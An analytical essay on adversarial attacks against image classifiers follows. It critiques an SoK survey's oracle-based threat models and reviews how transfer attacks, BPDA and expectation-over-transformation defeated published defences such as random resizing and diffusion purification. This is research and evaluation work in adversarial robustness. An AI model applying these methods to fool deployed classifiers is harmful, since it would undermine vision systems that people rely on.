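*Beyond ImageNet Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the target's data and has no model trained on it. The attacker has only ImageNet and a public model trained on ImageNet, but wants to fool classifiers for other tasks.

This attacker also trains a generator, but to disrupt a middle layer of the surrogate, which detects general features that other classifiers probably use too. The attacker doesn't try to change the surrogate's final output because it predicts ImageNet's classes, which may be irrelevant to the target's task. Training minimizes the cosine similarity between the layer's outputs for the original image and the altered one. To attack a new image, the attacker runs the generator once and limits each pixel's change to 10 on the scale from 0 to 255.

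Zhang and colleagues tested two additions. The first, random normalisation, changes the average and spread of the pixel values during training to imitate datasets with different brightness and contrast. The second, attention, averages the layer's feature maps to find the main object and concentrates the attack there. The table gives each target's accuracy in percent, with VGG-16 as the surrogate. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

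| Target | No attack | PGD | Basic generator | With random normalisation | With attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8 | 79.6 | 57.4 | 52.8 | 55.2 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.0 | 94.7 | 90.4 | 88.0 | 91.8 |
| Bird species, ResNet-50 | 87.4 | 80.7 | 32.7 | 26.1 | 25.0 |
| Car models, ResNet-50 | 94.4 | 87.5 | 39.6 | 20.6 | 22.2 |

The attack worked far better on birds and cars than on house numbers. ImageNet contains many photographs of birds and cars, so the attacker's images were closer to those tasks than the label "other data" implies. Developers also often build classifiers for narrow tasks from a network pretrained on ImageNet. If the targets' developers did this, the attacker had part of the targets' training data.

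The choice of surrogate also affected the results. An earlier attack called CDA uses the same generator architecture but targets the surrogate's final output instead of a middle layer. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, CDA reduced average accuracy on CIFAR-10, SVHN and two similar datasets to 66.0%, and the basic generator reduced it to 59.9%. With DenseNet-169, CDA was slightly stronger, at 65.1% against 66.7%. Disrupting a middle layer is therefore not always an improvement by itself, but the version with random normalisation beat CDA with all four surrogates.

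### Where a downloaded model belongs

LGV and Beyond ImageNet Attack both start from a model that someone else trained. *SoK*'s catalogue has no oracle for such a model and uses data plus training information instead. Comparing *SoK*'s entries with the original papers shows what this substitute leaves out.

| Attack | Information according to *SoK* | What the attacker used |
|---|---|---|
| LGV | possible architectures, training data, exact training function | a trained ResNet-50, the training data, a training procedure of the attacker's own |
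| *Adversarial Example Games*, separate training sets | exact architecture, data from the same distribution, loss and optimiser | the same, but with a different optimiser from the target's |
| Beyond ImageNet Attack, other tasks | possible architectures, other data, exact training function | an ImageNet model, ImageNet images, a training procedure of the attacker's own |

O_Train stands for the defender's own training function, but LGV doesn't require the attacker to know how the eight targets were trained. In *Adversarial Example Games*, the attacker used the ExtraAdam optimiser, while the targets were trained using stochastic gradient descent with a line search, so the attack did not rely on knowing the target's optimiser. In *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, the attacker never used the specialised training framework that produced the bird and car classifiers.

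The entry for possible architectures has a similar problem. O_SPA can't represent an LGV attacker who uses versions of a ResNet-50 against VGG19, because that attacker has only a wrong guess at the target's architecture.

A separate oracle, O_P, could return a trained model's architecture and parameters. An attacker with the dataset, that model's training function and enough computing power could train an equivalent model, so this combination dominates O_P if we accept a model drawn from the same distribution. O_P doesn't dominate the combination, because an attacker generally can't recover the training images or procedure from a trained model. An attacker needs only O_P to run PGD on a downloaded model, but also needs the training images to run LGV. *SoK* lists information in a way that obscures this difference.

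O_P doesn't fit neatly into one of the four categories either. If the bird company built its classifier from a public ResNet-50, that download contains an early version of the target's own parameters, which is model information. If the company trained from scratch on the same dataset as the downloaded model, the two models are related only through data. An author who lists O_P should therefore say how the downloaded model is related to the target. Suya and colleagues also classify pretrained models separately from the attacker's own data.

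### Why adversarial examples transfer

According to Suya and colleagues, transfer depends on how similar the surrogate and the target are, especially in their decision boundaries, and on whether the attack finds images that fool more than just the surrogate. *Adversarial Example Games* illustrates the second condition with an experiment on CIFAR-10. Images from FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, fooled other models only 10.4% of the time, about as often as such models get ordinary images wrong. Images from APGD-CE, a version of PGD that raises the loss as far as it can within the budget, fooled them 97.5% of the time. If two boundaries are close but not identical, an image that barely crosses one often won't cross the other.

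Gubri and colleagues offer a related explanation, in which the target's loss is a shifted copy of the surrogate's. An adversarial image on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss falls off the peak after a small shift, while one on a broad peak stays high. Their measurements fit this explanation. The sharpest curvature of the loss with respect to the parameters was 558 for the original ResNet-50 and 30 for the average of the forty versions, and images made with LGV also lay on broader peaks. But flatness doesn't fully explain transfer, because individual saved versions were flatter than the original (168 on average) but transferred less well on their own.

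Gubri and colleagues summarise earlier studies of the directions in which an image can change. One found a 44-dimensional space of adversarial changes on MNIST, and different models shared 25 of those dimensions. Another proved that linear classifiers trained on independent samples from the same distribution are very likely to share adversarial directions. O_D′ can therefore be enough for linear classifiers.

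### More surrogates, the same data, a different training method

The ten-weight classifier shows why several surrogates can help. The attacker needs at least nine of the ten signs. Suppose a surrogate has each sign right with probability 0.8, independently of the others. One surrogate then gives the attacker at least nine correct signs 38% of the time. With five independent surrogates, a majority vote on each sign is right 94% of the time, and the attacker gets at least nine correct signs 89% of the time. If all five surrogates make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 38%.

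*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) derives a general upper bound on the error in transfer, which becomes tighter with more surrogates, simpler surrogates and less dependence between them. One version of the bound assumes that the surrogates and the target come from the same distribution, such as that of all accurate models. This assumption may not hold if the attacker has the wrong kind of surrogate.

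Experiments show the same tendency. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), an ordinary attack using four surrogates succeeded on average 45.2% of the time against eight targets, compared with 40.6% for what appears to be the same attack using three. A selective version, which seems to use three of the four surrogates at each step, also reached 45.2% and reduced memory use from 18.4 to 13.3 gigabytes. LGV similarly rotates through its surrogates to save resources.

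*Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) used a much larger pool of 64 surrogates, with seven targets. The attacker's loss on the targets fell exponentially as the number of surrogates grew. The surrogates differed in architecture, settings and training data, so larger ensembles were usually more varied too. The result supports collecting many different public models, but doesn't separate the effect of number from that of variety.

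*Adversarial Example Games* allows a rough comparison for training data. Both columns below give success rates in percent for attacks from one ResNet-18 on others trained on CIFAR-10, with the same perturbation budget.

| Attack | Separate sets of 10,000 images | Same training data |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 56.8 | 74.6 |
| Random resizing | 84.0 | 90.2 |
| Translation-invariant | 9.1 | 26.5 |
| Skip gradient | 60.5 | 79.5 |
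| Generator | 87.0 | 97.1 |

All five attacks did better with the same training data, by 6 to 19 percentage points. But CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the models in the right-hand column probably learned from five times as many images as the others. Larger training sets might make separately trained networks more alike even if those sets don't overlap. A cleaner test would keep the number of images fixed and vary only how many the surrogate shares with the target.

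LGV provides the clearest test of the training method. In every case, the attacker started from the same model, used the same architecture and dataset, and ran the same number of attack steps. Ten more passes over the training data at a high learning rate raised the attack's success rate against ResNet-50 from 45.3% to 95.4%. The extra training uses more computing power, but far less than training a new model, since the original took 130 passes.

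### Is training information an unstated assumption?

Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that training information is essential to transferable attacks and that papers assume it without stating it. The second point holds for LGV, whose stated threat model rules out queries but doesn't list the training data, even though the attacker uses the whole ImageNet training set and the target models were also trained on ImageNet.

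*Adversarial Example Games* had already pointed out in 2020 that earlier transfer attacks relied on a source model trained on the target's dataset, and it lists the attacker's information in a formal definition. Zhang and colleagues designed their attack to avoid relying on such a model.

A transferable attacker needs a procedure for training a surrogate, or a model that someone else has trained, but none of the three attacks needed the defender's exact procedure. LGV made its surrogates with extra training that reduced their accuracy, which a defender would be unlikely to want. Researchers could test whether the defender's procedure helps an attacker by training surrogates with and without it while keeping the architecture, data and attack the same. Fenaux and Kerschbaum instead compare results from different papers, where all of these vary.

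Standard training procedures are public, which is a good reason to assume that an attacker can obtain surrogates. The 64 surrogates in *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* all came from two public software libraries, Torchvision and Timm. The list of oracles is still necessary, because an attacker may know every common procedure without knowing which one the company used, and the company's photographs may not be public. An attacker can obtain O_D for a model trained on ImageNet by downloading the dataset, but obtaining it for the bird service might take a break-in or help from an employee.

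Kerckhoffs' principle suggests that a defender should plan for an attacker who has the training procedure. It also gives a reason not to rely on keeping the photographs secret, because a company can replace a leaked key in minutes, but replacing 50,000 photographs would mean sending the wardens out again and retraining the model.

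## Defence information: what the attacker knows about the protection

A defender can also protect a finished model, for example by randomly altering every image before the model classifies it. *SoK* defines three oracles for what an attacker might know about such a defence, and Theorem 4 ranks them from most to least informative. O_FA returns the algorithm and its parameters, O_PA returns the algorithm and a set of candidate parameters, and O_SPD returns only candidate algorithms and candidate parameters. An attacker might get these candidates from someone with partial inside knowledge. An attacker who knows nothing about the defence has none of the three oracles.

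### A classifier that resizes its input at random

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, tested a random defence on ImageNet photographs of 299 by 299 pixels. The defence resizes each photograph to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels, places it at random in a frame of 331 by 331, and fills the rest with zeros, which gives 12,528 possible patterns. It lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs only slightly. The network Inception-v3 still classified 97.3% correctly in a set where it made no errors without the defence.

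| Oracle | What the attacker receives | How the attacker can use it |
|---|---|---|
| O_FA | Resize and pad; sizes 299 to 330 | Draw patterns exactly as the defender does |
| O_PA | Resize and pad; sizes 299 to 330 or 310 to 330 | Draw patterns from both ranges |
| O_SPD | Resizing, JPEG compression or blurring, with possible settings | Look for an image that survives all three |
| None | Nothing | Attack the bare model |

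Xie and colleagues used the second range in the O_PA row when they entered the defence in a 2017 contest, so someone who knew the method from their main experiments could still have had the wrong range. An attacker who knows only the method needs a candidate set that includes every range the defender might have chosen.

The printed O_SPD keeps algorithms and parameters in two separate sets, so it doesn't show which parameters belong to which algorithm. A JPEG quality setting doesn't apply to resizing, for example, so a single set of algorithm-parameter pairs would be clearer. If the attacker isn't sure that there is a defence, "no defence" should be one of the candidates.

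None of these oracles reveals which pattern the defender will draw for a particular image. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists the random values and their distribution separately as things an attacker might know. The catalogue in *SoK* has no entry for the values, so an author would have to add one for an attacker who can predict them.

An attacker who knows the distribution can use a method called Expectation over Transformation. At each step, the attacker draws k patterns t₁, …, t_k and averages their gradients:

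∇ₓ E[ L(f(t(x)), y) ] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

Suppose that raising one pixel value by one unit changes the loss by +3 under one pattern and by −2 under each of three others. An attacker who computes the gradient on the first pattern alone will raise the value. An attacker who averages over all four will lower it, because the average change is −0.75.

Xie and colleagues tested three attackers with the Carlini-Wagner attack, a strong white-box method. These are the accuracies of the defended Inception-v3:

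| Attacker | Oracle | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the defence | None | 96.9% |
| Knows the range, computes on one fixed pattern | O_FA | 97.4% |
| Knows the range, computes on 21 fixed patterns | O_FA | 62.9% |

They considered an attack on all 12,528 patterns computationally impossible. Their most damaging attack, a one-step method on the same 21 patterns with a budget of 10 on the scale from 0 to 255, left accuracy at 32.8%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* then applied Expectation over Transformation with a slightly smaller budget, about 8, and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though it counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

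The last two attackers in the table and the one who reached 0.0% all had O_FA, so the differences between their results come from the attack algorithm. Knowing the range did not help the attacker who used one pattern. Neither study tested an attacker with O_PA or O_SPD. In this example, O_PA would probably be almost as good as O_FA, because the wider range includes every pattern in the narrower one.

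### Running the defence and differentiating it

Some defences have no useful gradient. JPEG compression, for instance, rounds numbers, so a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect or a sudden one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced a way round this called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). If g is the defence and f the classifier, the attacker runs the real g on the image, then computes the gradient as if g had left the image unchanged:

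∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

This works when g(x) is close to x. The gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. Using the approximation in both directions, without ever running g, failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another.

The attacker must be able to run the defence, but needs only a rough approximation of its derivative. An attacker who knows only that some mild preprocessing takes place can't run the defence.

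*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared defences that try to clean an image before classification. BPDA's crude derivative works fairly well against blurring filters and JPEG compression, which mostly preserve the image. It works much less well against diffusion-based defences, which noticeably change even an ordinary image, so an attacker can gain more there by computing the defence's actual gradient.

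### Where a detector belongs

Other defences reject images that look adversarial instead of altering them. In the adversarial example game, such a detector could be the distinguisher D, which *SoK* introduces as a model of the system's detection capabilities. It could also be part of Classify, the defender's procedure for labelling images, which includes any defences.

If the detector is part of D, the attacker can check every candidate against it before submitting one, because O_Dist gives the attacker an exact copy of D by default. If the detector is part of Classify, the attacker knows nothing about it unless the author adds a defence oracle.

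It can also affect who wins. When D rejects an image, the attacker loses. But *SoK* includes a "no label" symbol, ⊥, in the set of labels, and an untargeted attack succeeds whenever the returned label differs from the true one. If Classify returned ⊥ for a rejected image, the rejection would count as a successful attack, so Classify would have to return the game's termination symbol, ∅, instead.

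It seems better to list detectors as defences and keep D for limits on the image, such as a perturbation budget, even though a detector fits the printed D in that both take only the submitted image as input. An author can then use the three defence oracles to specify how much the attacker knows about the detector.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had already graded attackers by what they know about a detector. They studied ten detectors, found ways past them, and considered three attackers, following earlier work by Biggio and colleagues:

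| Attacker | Knowledge of the detector | Nearest oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge | Unaware that it exists | None |
| Limited-knowledge | The scheme and how the defender trained it, but not the trained detector or the exact training data | O_PA |
| Perfect-knowledge | The scheme and its parameters | O_FA |

The limited-knowledge attacker can train their own detector and practise on it, much as a transferable attacker uses a surrogate. O_PA represents this attacker awkwardly because the candidate set must contain every detector the training could have produced. O_Train doesn't help because it covers only the target model's training. None of the three attackers corresponds to O_SPD.

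The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) uses the same three levels but defines the middle one differently. Its limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and the features it examines, but not its architecture or training data. "Limited-knowledge", like "grey-box", therefore describes attackers who know different things in different papers.

A detector can also fail against an attacker who knows nothing about it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined a detector that measures an input's distance from its neighbours, and found that it missed high-confidence adversarial examples made without knowledge of it.

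### Full knowledge and weaker attackers

Under Kerckhoffs' principle, the defender should assume that the attacker knows everything but a replaceable key. The random pattern in the resizing defence is like such a key in that the defender draws a new one for every image and the attacker can't see it. However, there are only 12,528 patterns, equivalent to a key of less than 14 bits. In a good cipher, a message that an attacker forges for one key is useless with the others, but here a single image can fool the model under nearly all the patterns, so the attacker doesn't have to guess the right one.

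Assuming full knowledge also makes practical sense, because researchers publish their defences, often with code, and a company that adopts one can't assume attackers haven't read about it. Of the nine defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, four had complete source code available at the time. The paper's minimum for a convincing threat model is less than full knowledge: the attacker knows the architecture and training algorithm, and has query access.

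Results for weaker attackers are still useful, because a defence that fails against an attacker with full knowledge may work against one who knows less. *Beware the Black-Box* examines nine defences to see whether those that fail against adaptive white-box attackers withstand adaptive black-box ones. The contest gives some idea of how well a defence might work against attacks not designed for it, since most of the people who wrote the attacks presumably didn't know which defences they would face. Xie and colleagues combined their defence with adversarial training (training a model on adversarial examples) and scored 0.924 against 156 attacks, compared with 0.773 for adversarial training alone.

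Testing a defence against a less-informed attacker can also reveal that the attack used in the better-informed test was weak. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% under a white-box attack, but only 67% on adversarial examples computed on another model. A white-box attacker could have made the same examples, so the white-box attack behind the 80% figure was weak. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* later reduced accuracy to 30% with BPDA.

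### The evaluations of 2018 and 2020

An adaptive attack is one that somebody designs for a particular defence after its authors have fully specified it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* applied such attacks to nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR conference, all without mathematical proofs and all evaluated against white-box attackers. Seven relied on spoiling the gradient. The study broke six of these completely and one partly. For several, it gives the accuracy that the defence's authors had reported as well as the new figure:

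| Defence | Dataset | Reported accuracy | After the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| The same with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

At most some of the rows show a drop that comes only from knowing the defence. The attackers behind the reported figures for thermometer encoding and random resizing already knew the defence, and the later attackers used that knowledge better. With the input transformations, the earlier attacker didn't know that any transformation took place, so the drop reflects both new knowledge and a better algorithm.

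The remaining two defences used forms of adversarial training, and the study could not reduce their claimed accuracy. One kept 47% on CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8, and the other kept 15% with half that budget. This kind of defence lies entirely in the model's parameters, so a white-box attacker has nothing more to learn about it. *SoK* is inconsistent about this. Its worked example of PGD against an adversarially trained model includes O_FA in the attacker's set of oracles, but the matching table lists no defence information, and the printed algorithm never uses the oracle's output.

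By 2020, adaptive attacks had become the standard test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, whose designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves, and circumvented them all. No single strategy worked for every defence, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. O_FA in a threat model therefore does not show that a defence was tested thoroughly. The oracle specifies what the attacker could use, and two teams with the same oracle can reach opposite conclusions about a defence.

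### Diffusion-based purification

The same thing has happened with newer defences. In 2022, Nie and colleagues proposed DiffPure, which adds random noise to an image and then removes it in many small steps with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into pictures. This is meant to remove the adversarial change along with the noise. To compute the exact gradient, an attacker has to work backwards through all the steps, which normally takes too much memory, so Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with an approximate gradient.

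*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) avoids the memory problem by saving only the intermediate images and the random noise, and recalculating each step when needed. The table compares its results on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, with those of earlier attacks. DiffAttack, an earlier method, uses a substitute for the usual loss.

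| Attack on DiffPure's type of purifier | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate gradient, as Nie and colleagues reported | 89.02% | 70.64% |
| DiffAttack, as its authors reported | 87.50% | 46.88% |
| DiffAttack, rerun by Du and colleagues | 89.00% | 55.49% |
| Exact gradient, one purified copy per image | 89.00% | 45.69% |
| Exact gradient, average over 50 purified copies | 93.33% | 42.75% |

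All these attackers knew the defence and its parameters, so the fall from about 71% to 43% reflects better use of the same information, along with some differences in how the researchers counted success. Because the defence is random, an attack looks stronger than it is if a tester records a success the first time a run gives the wrong label. Du and colleagues instead save the finished images and test them again with fresh noise.

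Other purifiers did even worse against exact gradients. A version with a different kind of diffusion model fell from a reported 54.69% under DiffAttack to 35.29%. A purifier based on an energy function, which scores how plausible an image is, kept 6.08%.

Other recent work suggests that the first figures were too high. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites one study that found the early gains overestimated and another that put the accuracy at 45.83%. In *Keep It Real* (2025), accuracy with a weaker, nine-step purifier fell to 14.1% after 100 attack steps, but the test used only 64 images, all of which the model had classified correctly before the attack. That attack took two days on two high-end graphics processors, and a list of oracles doesn't show how much computation an attack needs.

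*TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% for two standard diffusion purifiers under DiffBreak, an attack designed for such defences. DiffBreak makes smooth, large-scale changes that the purifier has trouble removing, and it limits them by how similar the image looks, not by a fixed budget per pixel. The test again used 64 images, in three trials. It shows that an attack's designer can exploit knowledge of how purification works, but we can't compare this result directly with the figures at 8/255.

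### What the survey left untested

Fenaux and Kerschbaum surveyed 83 papers and report that none used any defence information. They therefore left the category out of their tables, so their survey provides no evidence about how useful the three defence oracles are to an attacker. The claim that no paper used defence information isn't quite right, because the 83 include the paper that introduced DiffPure, whose own evaluation used an approximate gradient computed through the purifier. Fenaux and Kerschbaum may have counted only papers that propose attacks.

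They explain that defence information is more relevant to adaptive attacks. This is true almost by definition, since an attack is adaptive if its designer uses knowledge of the defence. It is also a fair reason to leave the column empty for attacks on undefended models, which have no defence to know about, and for white-box attacks on adversarially trained models.

This argument is less convincing for attackers without the parameters. A transferable attacker who learns that the company used adversarial training can train a surrogate the same way, and an author could list that fact under either defence or training. An attacker with queries may not need a defence oracle to adapt to the defence. If the queries pass through the defence, a surrogate trained on the replies will imitate the defended model, including some of the defence's effects, even if the attacker doesn't know what the defence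 is.

The random-resizing defence would be a good way to test how much the oracles help an attacker. Researchers could give four attackers the same model, photographs, perturbation budget and number of gradient computations. One would average over the true range of sizes, one over several candidate ranges, and one over several kinds of preprocessing, while the last would attack the model as if it had no defence. Xie and colleagues tested only the first and last of these, and their best-informed attacker used a poor algorithm.

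## What the survey of published attacks shows

Fenaux and Kerschbaum used the oracles to record what the attackers in a set of published papers knew. They then compared the attacks' success rates to find out which information helps most. The comparison depends on which oracles they chose for each attack. Their worked example, PGD, is a good test of those choices because it is simple and well known.

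### Coding five PGD attackers

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry et al.), *SoK*'s source for PGD, considers five attackers on an adversarially trained network. Two compute their images on the target itself, and three compute them on another network and transfer them. *SoK* codes the five attackers as follows.

| Where the attacker computes the images | Model | Data | Training | Defence |
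|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the target, with the training loss | Parameters | None | Loss function | None |
| On the target, with the difference between scores as the loss | Parameters | None | None | Full awareness |
| On a separately trained copy | Scores and architecture | Training data | Original function | Full awareness |
| On a copy trained only on unaltered images | Scores and architecture | Training data | Original function | None |
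| On a network with a different architecture | Possible architectures | Training data | Original function | Full awareness |

*SoK* describes the attacker who uses the training loss as fully aware of the defence in its text, but leaves this out of its table. Its printed algorithm also replaces the loss function with the complete training function, although it uses only the loss.

The two attackers who work on the target should have the same entry under defence, because they have the same parameters and choosing a different loss gives neither of them any information about how the defender protected the model.

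Listing the scores is a mistake, because transferred attacks don't need them. The table correctly omits them for the attacker with a different architecture. Madry and colleagues call all three transferred attacks "black-box", so the coder may have taken that to mean query access, which is the kind of confusion the oracles are supposed to prevent.

The entries for the copy trained only on unaltered images contradict each other. The defender's original training function includes adversarial training, so an attacker who has that function knows the defence. The attacker needs only the rest of the function to train this copy.

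Most of these problems would disappear if coders listed only what the attack uses and treated adversarial training as training information, since it adds nothing outside the model. Re-coding the table this way changes six of its twenty entries, though another reader might count five or seven. The six are the three "full awareness" entries, the two that include scores, and one "original function" entry.

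*SoK* doesn't mention how many people coded the papers or how often they agreed. Ideally, two people would code every paper separately and report their agreement, for example as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. The PGD example suggests that agreement would be poor without written rules.

The survey has similar problems. One table lists the transferable version of an attack called SSAH as having only "other data", while another lists it as having the training data and more data from the same distribution. Fenaux and Kerschbaum leave this version out of their discussion, partly because it did worse than other attacks despite having more information, but it has more information only according to the second table.

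Coders also need a rule for experiments that use more information than the paper's threat model calls for. The threat model in *Adversarial Example Games* requires only a dataset similar to the target's. *SoK* codes the paper's main experiments as using the training data, which is fair if the survey records what attackers used, but not if it records what the paper assumes.

### From 83 papers to nine

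Fenaux and Kerschbaum collected 83 papers, which they describe as published in 2022 or later, although three date from 2020 and 2021. Many don't propose an attack on image classifiers. The list includes reviews, defences, and work on decision trees and quantum classifiers. They then chose twenty papers for "quality and relevance", without explaining how they judged either.

Nine of the twenty papers supply results for the evaluation. They contain fifteen attack variants, because several papers test attackers with different knowledge. For the other eleven papers, the survey lists only what the attacker knew and how the paper measured changes to the image.

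The evaluation covers untargeted attacks that make small changes to ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images. Fenaux and Kerschbaum used the success rates published in each paper rather than running the attacks themselves. Where they could, they compared attacks on the same public model, and otherwise on models with the same architecture. If a paper gave no error rate for unaltered images, they took one from another paper.

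Using published results avoids the risk of running someone else's attack badly. However, each team chose its own targets, images and perturbation budget, so the survey can't isolate the effect of what the attacker knows.

### Two ways to score an attack

The usual measure is the expected success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. It can overstate an attack's effect if the target was already inaccurate. If a model misclassifies 25% of ordinary photographs, an attacker who changes nothing has a success rate of 25%.

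*SoK* therefore introduces a relative performance score:

score = (success rate on adversarial images)² − (success rate on unaltered images)²

For example, *SoK* reports a 45.4% success rate on the network Inception-v3 for the LGV attack, which makes forty surrogates from one model. The network's ordinary error rate is 23.8%, so the score is 0.454² − 0.238² = 0.149. Scores range from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the altered images fooled the network less often than unaltered ones.

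The 23.8% ordinary error rate comes from another source and doesn't apply here, because Gubri and colleagues used only photographs that their targets classified correctly. The ordinary error rate was therefore 0, and the score should be 0.454², or 0.206. The same correction raises LGV's average score over three targets from 0.497 to 0.562.

The LGV paper's appendix gives ordinary accuracies, although *SoK* says the paper gives none. Inception-v3 classified 76.25% of the whole test set correctly, so the borrowed error rate almost exactly matched the network's error rate on that set, but it was wrong for the selected photographs.

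The squares cause a different problem. *SoK* doesn't derive them, and they make the same increase in errors count for more when the model was worse to begin with. The survey's own results for two white-box attacks, ACG and A³, show this:

| | ACG on five defended ImageNet models | A³ on twelve defended CIFAR-10 models |
|---|---|---|
| Error on unaltered images | 39.3% | 12.5% |
| Error on adversarial images | 68.5% | 42.1% |
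| Increase, in percentage points | 29.2 | 29.6 |
| Relative performance score | 0.314 | 0.163 |

ACG and A³ added almost the same number of errors, but ACG's score is nearly twice as high. ACG arguably deserves the higher rank because it fooled the models on at least 48% of the images they had got right before the attack, compared with 34% for A³. These shares assume that images the models already got wrong stayed wrong. But if the shares are the reason for ranking ACG higher, reporting them directly would be simpler than using the score.

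The score also falls as the target's ordinary error rate rises, even for a perfect attack. An attack that always succeeds scores 0.99 on a model with an error rate of 10%, and 0.64 on one with 60%. Testing attacks only on images that the target classifies correctly, as Gubri and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

### The results on ImageNet

The next table gives the reported success rates on undefended ImageNet models. BIA stands for Beyond ImageNet Attack, although this version attacks ImageNet itself. ATA was designed for vision transformers, a newer type of network. MASSA searches an image's frequency spectrum, and Pixle rearranges pixels. The L∞ limits are on a scale from 0 to 255.

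| What the attacker has | Attack | Success rate | Limit on changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the target | SSAH | 19.14% | L∞, 8 |
| No access to the target | LGV | 72.4% | L∞, 4 |
| No access to the target | ATA | 79.65% | L0, 1,024 pixels |
| No access to the target | BIA | 93.48% | L∞, 10 |
| Labels | MASSA | 99.49% | L2, size not stated |
| Scores | Pixle | 98.5% | L0, size not stated |
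| Parameters | SSAH | 95.56% | L∞, size not stated |
| Parameters | LGV | 97.1% | L∞, 4 |
| Parameters | BIA | 97.82% | L∞, 10 |
| Parameters | ATA | 100% | L0, size not stated |

Two of the four rates for attackers with parameters seem to be wrong. The 95.56% for SSAH is probably a misprint, because the detailed results in *SoK* give 98.56%, which also fits the printed score of 0.915.

The LGV figure matters more. Gubri and colleagues report exactly 97.1% for images computed on versions of one ResNet-50 and sent to another, separately trained ResNet-50, which makes this a transferable attack. The coder may have treated the two as the same model because they share an architecture. Without this entry, the range for attackers with parameters is 97.8% to 100%.

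LGV's 72.4% also depends on which results *SoK* selected. It is an average over three targets, using a version of LGV that adds momentum and random changes to the input. LGV alone averages 59.5% on those targets. Adding the misplaced ResNet-50 result raises the 72.4% to 78.6%, and taking the best version for each of the eight targets in the original paper gives 81.7%.

An attacker who saw only labels did slightly better than one who saw scores. This doesn't contradict the ordering, because these are two particular attacks with different limits on the image.

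*SoK*'s tables also leave out the query budget. Suya and colleagues report a 20% success rate for the best label-only attack within 10,000 queries, so MASSA presumably had more queries or a looser limit on changes. Without those numbers, MASSA's 99.49% success rate doesn't show how difficult the attack was.

### The results on CIFAR-10

AEG in this table is the generator from *Adversarial Example Games*.

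| What the attacker has | Attack | Undefended models | Defended models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access; training data | AEG | 92.62% | 47.52% |
| No access; data from the same distribution | AEG | 87.0% | not tested |
| No access; other data | BIA | 47.19% | not tested |
| Scores | Pixle | 100% | not tested |
| Parameters | SSAH | 99.96% | 21.32% |
| Parameters | A³ | not tested | 42.13% |
| Parameters | ACG | not tested | 41.70% |

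AEG, a transferable attacker, had success rates of 52.2%, 49.9%, 41.4%, 47.5% and 21.6% on the five defended models, an average of 42.52%. The printed average of 47.52% is an arithmetic error or a misprint. Attackers who had the parameters succeeded about 42% of the time, so AEG's apparent lead is less than one percentage point, and the attacks had different targets.

### Are transferable attacks easier than people thought?

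*SoK* concludes that the transferable setting "might not be as difficult as previously thought", a conclusion Fenaux had already drawn in the thesis abstract. The main evidence is that the best transferable attack on undefended CIFAR-10 models came within 7.3 percentage points of the best white-box attack.

The transferable attack failed on about one image in 14 and the white-box attack on one in 2,500, a gap of 7.3 percentage points. The gap matters to a researcher who wants to know how much knowing the model's parameters helps an attack, but an attacker who needs only one altered photograph would hardly notice it, and a defender would find both results unacceptable.

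BIA provides the best support for the conclusion on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues tested the same kind of generator, with the same budget, as a transferable attack and as a white-box attack. The transferable attack succeeded 93.48% of the time and the white-box attack 97.82%. However, *SoK* averages the transferable results over five networks and the white-box results over two others. A white-box attacker could also run PGD directly on the target instead of using a generator.

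BIA's larger perturbation budget, 10 against LGV's 4, probably accounts for part of its success. On Inception-v3, BIA's success rate was 85.76% and LGV's was 45.4%. BIA's figure includes photographs that the network misclassified before the attack, but without them its success rate is still at least 81%. The remaining gap of about 36 points could come from the algorithm, the budget, or both.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum acknowledge that the comparison of transferable attacks on ImageNet is "disparate", and suspect that BIA did better because of both its algorithm and the different limits on changes to the images. They don't repeat this caution in their general conclusion about transferable attacks.

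ATA is even harder to compare with the others. It rewrites 1,024 pixels, about 2% of a 224 by 224 photograph, and the survey doesn't show whether this is a larger or smaller advantage than changing every pixel value by up to 10.

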